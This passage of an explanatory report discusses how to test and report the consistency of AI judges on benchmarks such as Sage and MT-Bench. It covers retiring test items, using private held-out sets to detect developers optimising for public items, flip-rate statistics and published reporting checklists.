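The accuracy test works only if someone records and dates the forecasts before the questions resolve. Some questions resolve before 2028, so their answers will become available gradually, and the training data for a 2029 model might include them all. By then, few people will still use the models that made the early forecasts.

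The results would still be valuable, because the 2028 questions could show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years. The evidence for that link comes from forecasts of events only a few months ahead. Most judges don't make predictions, though, and no future event will show whether a judge gave an essay the right grade.

### Replacing the test on schedule

Benchmark developers can announce in advance when they will retire a set of items, then publish the retired items so that outsiders can check them. This suits tests without human labels particularly well. Sage's developers could replace its questions and answers fairly easily, whereas replacing MT-Bench's items would mean collecting about 3,000 new human votes.

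After a benchmark's items are replaced, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone measures how much harder or easier the new items are. Running several unchanged judges on both versions would show this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers that distinguish a major redesign from smaller additions and bug fixes. Without them, a reader could mistake a change in the test for a change in the judge.

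### How can a private set reveal optimisation?

ISED recommends keeping part of a test private as a control. If a judge does much better on the public items than on equally hard private ones, its developer may have optimised for the public items.

Suppose a judge flips on 10% of 500 public pairs and 15% of 500 private pairs. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{0.15-0.10}{\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500}+\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{500}}} = \frac{0.05}{0.0209} \approx 2.4$$

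Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. It is better to test the difference directly in this way than to check whether the confidence intervals overlap. ISED suggests that when they do, there may be no statistical reason to think that one score is better, but the 95% intervals overlap even in this example, running from 7.7% to 12.9% for the public pairs and from 12.1% to 18.4% for the private ones.

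A leaderboard needs a stricter threshold because it tests many judges. If 20 judges had done nothing wrong, there would still be about a 15% chance that at least one had a gap of at least 2.4 standard errors in the suspicious direction.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Sage makes 15 pairs from the six answers to each question, so a difficult question can cause several flips at once. If flips on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 1.55. The gap is then only about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

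ISED calls the amount of data to withhold an open question, but argues for a large share because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data. A large private set also helps measure the gap precisely. With 1,000 pairs in total, an even split gives the most precise estimate. If only 100 pairs were private, the same five-point gap would be about 1.4 standard errors.

None of this works if the private pairs are harder than the public ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 7% of Sage's easy pairs and 25% of its hard ones. If about 16% of the public pairs and 44% of the private ones were hard, a judge like Gemini would flip on about 10% of the public set and 15% of the private set, even if nobody had optimised it for the public set. The safest method is to create all the pairs in the same way, then divide them at random before publishing any. Pairs that share a question should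 go into the same set.

If the private set was made after the public one, judges that predate the public set can serve as a control. If they also flip five points more often on the private pairs, those pairs are probably harder than the public ones.

A model that scores the same on public and private items may still have an inflated score. Comparing the two scores can reveal that the developer optimised for the public items, but not that it trained the model for the kind of consistency check both sets use.

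### What should a report contain?

A low flip rate can come from good judgement, frequent ties or a preference for long answers, so readers need other figures to interpret it. The table lists what a report on a judge's consistency should include, along with the recommendations from two published lists. Norman and colleagues' Minimum Viable Validation Protocol is for people about to use a judge, and the checklist from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks is for people who build benchmarks.

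| What to report | Validation protocol | Benchmark checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of trivial judges | No | No, but it asks whether errors have unintended causes |
| Accuracy beside consistency | Yes, on at least two benchmarks | Only a comparison with similar benchmarks |
| Share of ties | No | No |
| Noise between repeated runs | Yes, from at least three runs | Uncertainty for all main scores |
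| Human baseline, measured in the same way | No | No, but it asks who the human raters were |
| Exact judge version and prompt | No | No |
| Scores on public and private items | No | Held-out items and contamination tests |

The protocol has five steps. Users should report a chance-corrected score such as kappa, measure position bias by showing each pair in both orders, and repeat the test at temperature 0. They should use one benchmark based on preferences and another based on correctness. Finally, if test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

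That last step can miss judges that flip often, because it measures the balance between positions rather than the number of flips. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the other half, whatever the answers are. Each position wins half the time, so the judge's position bias is 0, and it gives the same verdict whenever a pair is repeated in the same order. It passes the last step even though it flips on every pair. The first step would catch this judge because its kappa would be about zero, but milder cases are harder to spot. GPT-4o mini, for example, would pass on MT-Bench with a position bias of 0.047, although it flipped on 12.7% of the pairs. The protocol should therefore also require the flip rate.

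The flip rate is hard to interpret without the share of ties. A judge that calls every close pair a tie may flip less often without getting better at choosing. A report should give the share of ties in each order, and the flip rate among pairs where the judge picked a winner both times.

Bean and colleagues' checklist covers more of the test's design, including defining what is being measured, choosing representative items, analysing errors and preparing for contamination. Under the checklist, developers who reuse another benchmark's data should also report that benchmark's weaknesses. Sage's developers would have to do this for RewardBench 2, which supplied most of their questions. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped.

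Official guidance covers some items missing from the two lists. ISED asks evaluators who use an AI judge to report its version and prompt. In its guidance, the international network adds the provider, settings and version of the code, and tells evaluators to keep full logs of the judge's work. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it, so a report should also give the dates of the runs.

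NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who study AI agents, ran each task five times and want repetition to be a basic requirement.

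Their reason applies to judges too. A judge that flips on 10% of pairs in every run may flip on the same pairs each time or on different ones. If the pairs are the same, its developer can study them and send similar cases to a person. If they change, it's much harder to know which verdicts to trust. The average flip rate is the same in both cases, so reports should include results for each pair.

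Evaluators can publish those results without revealing the private items if they identify each pair by a number and list only the judge's verdicts. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to release full transcripts, which would expose the items. For a private test, evaluators could wait to publish the transcripts until they retire the items.
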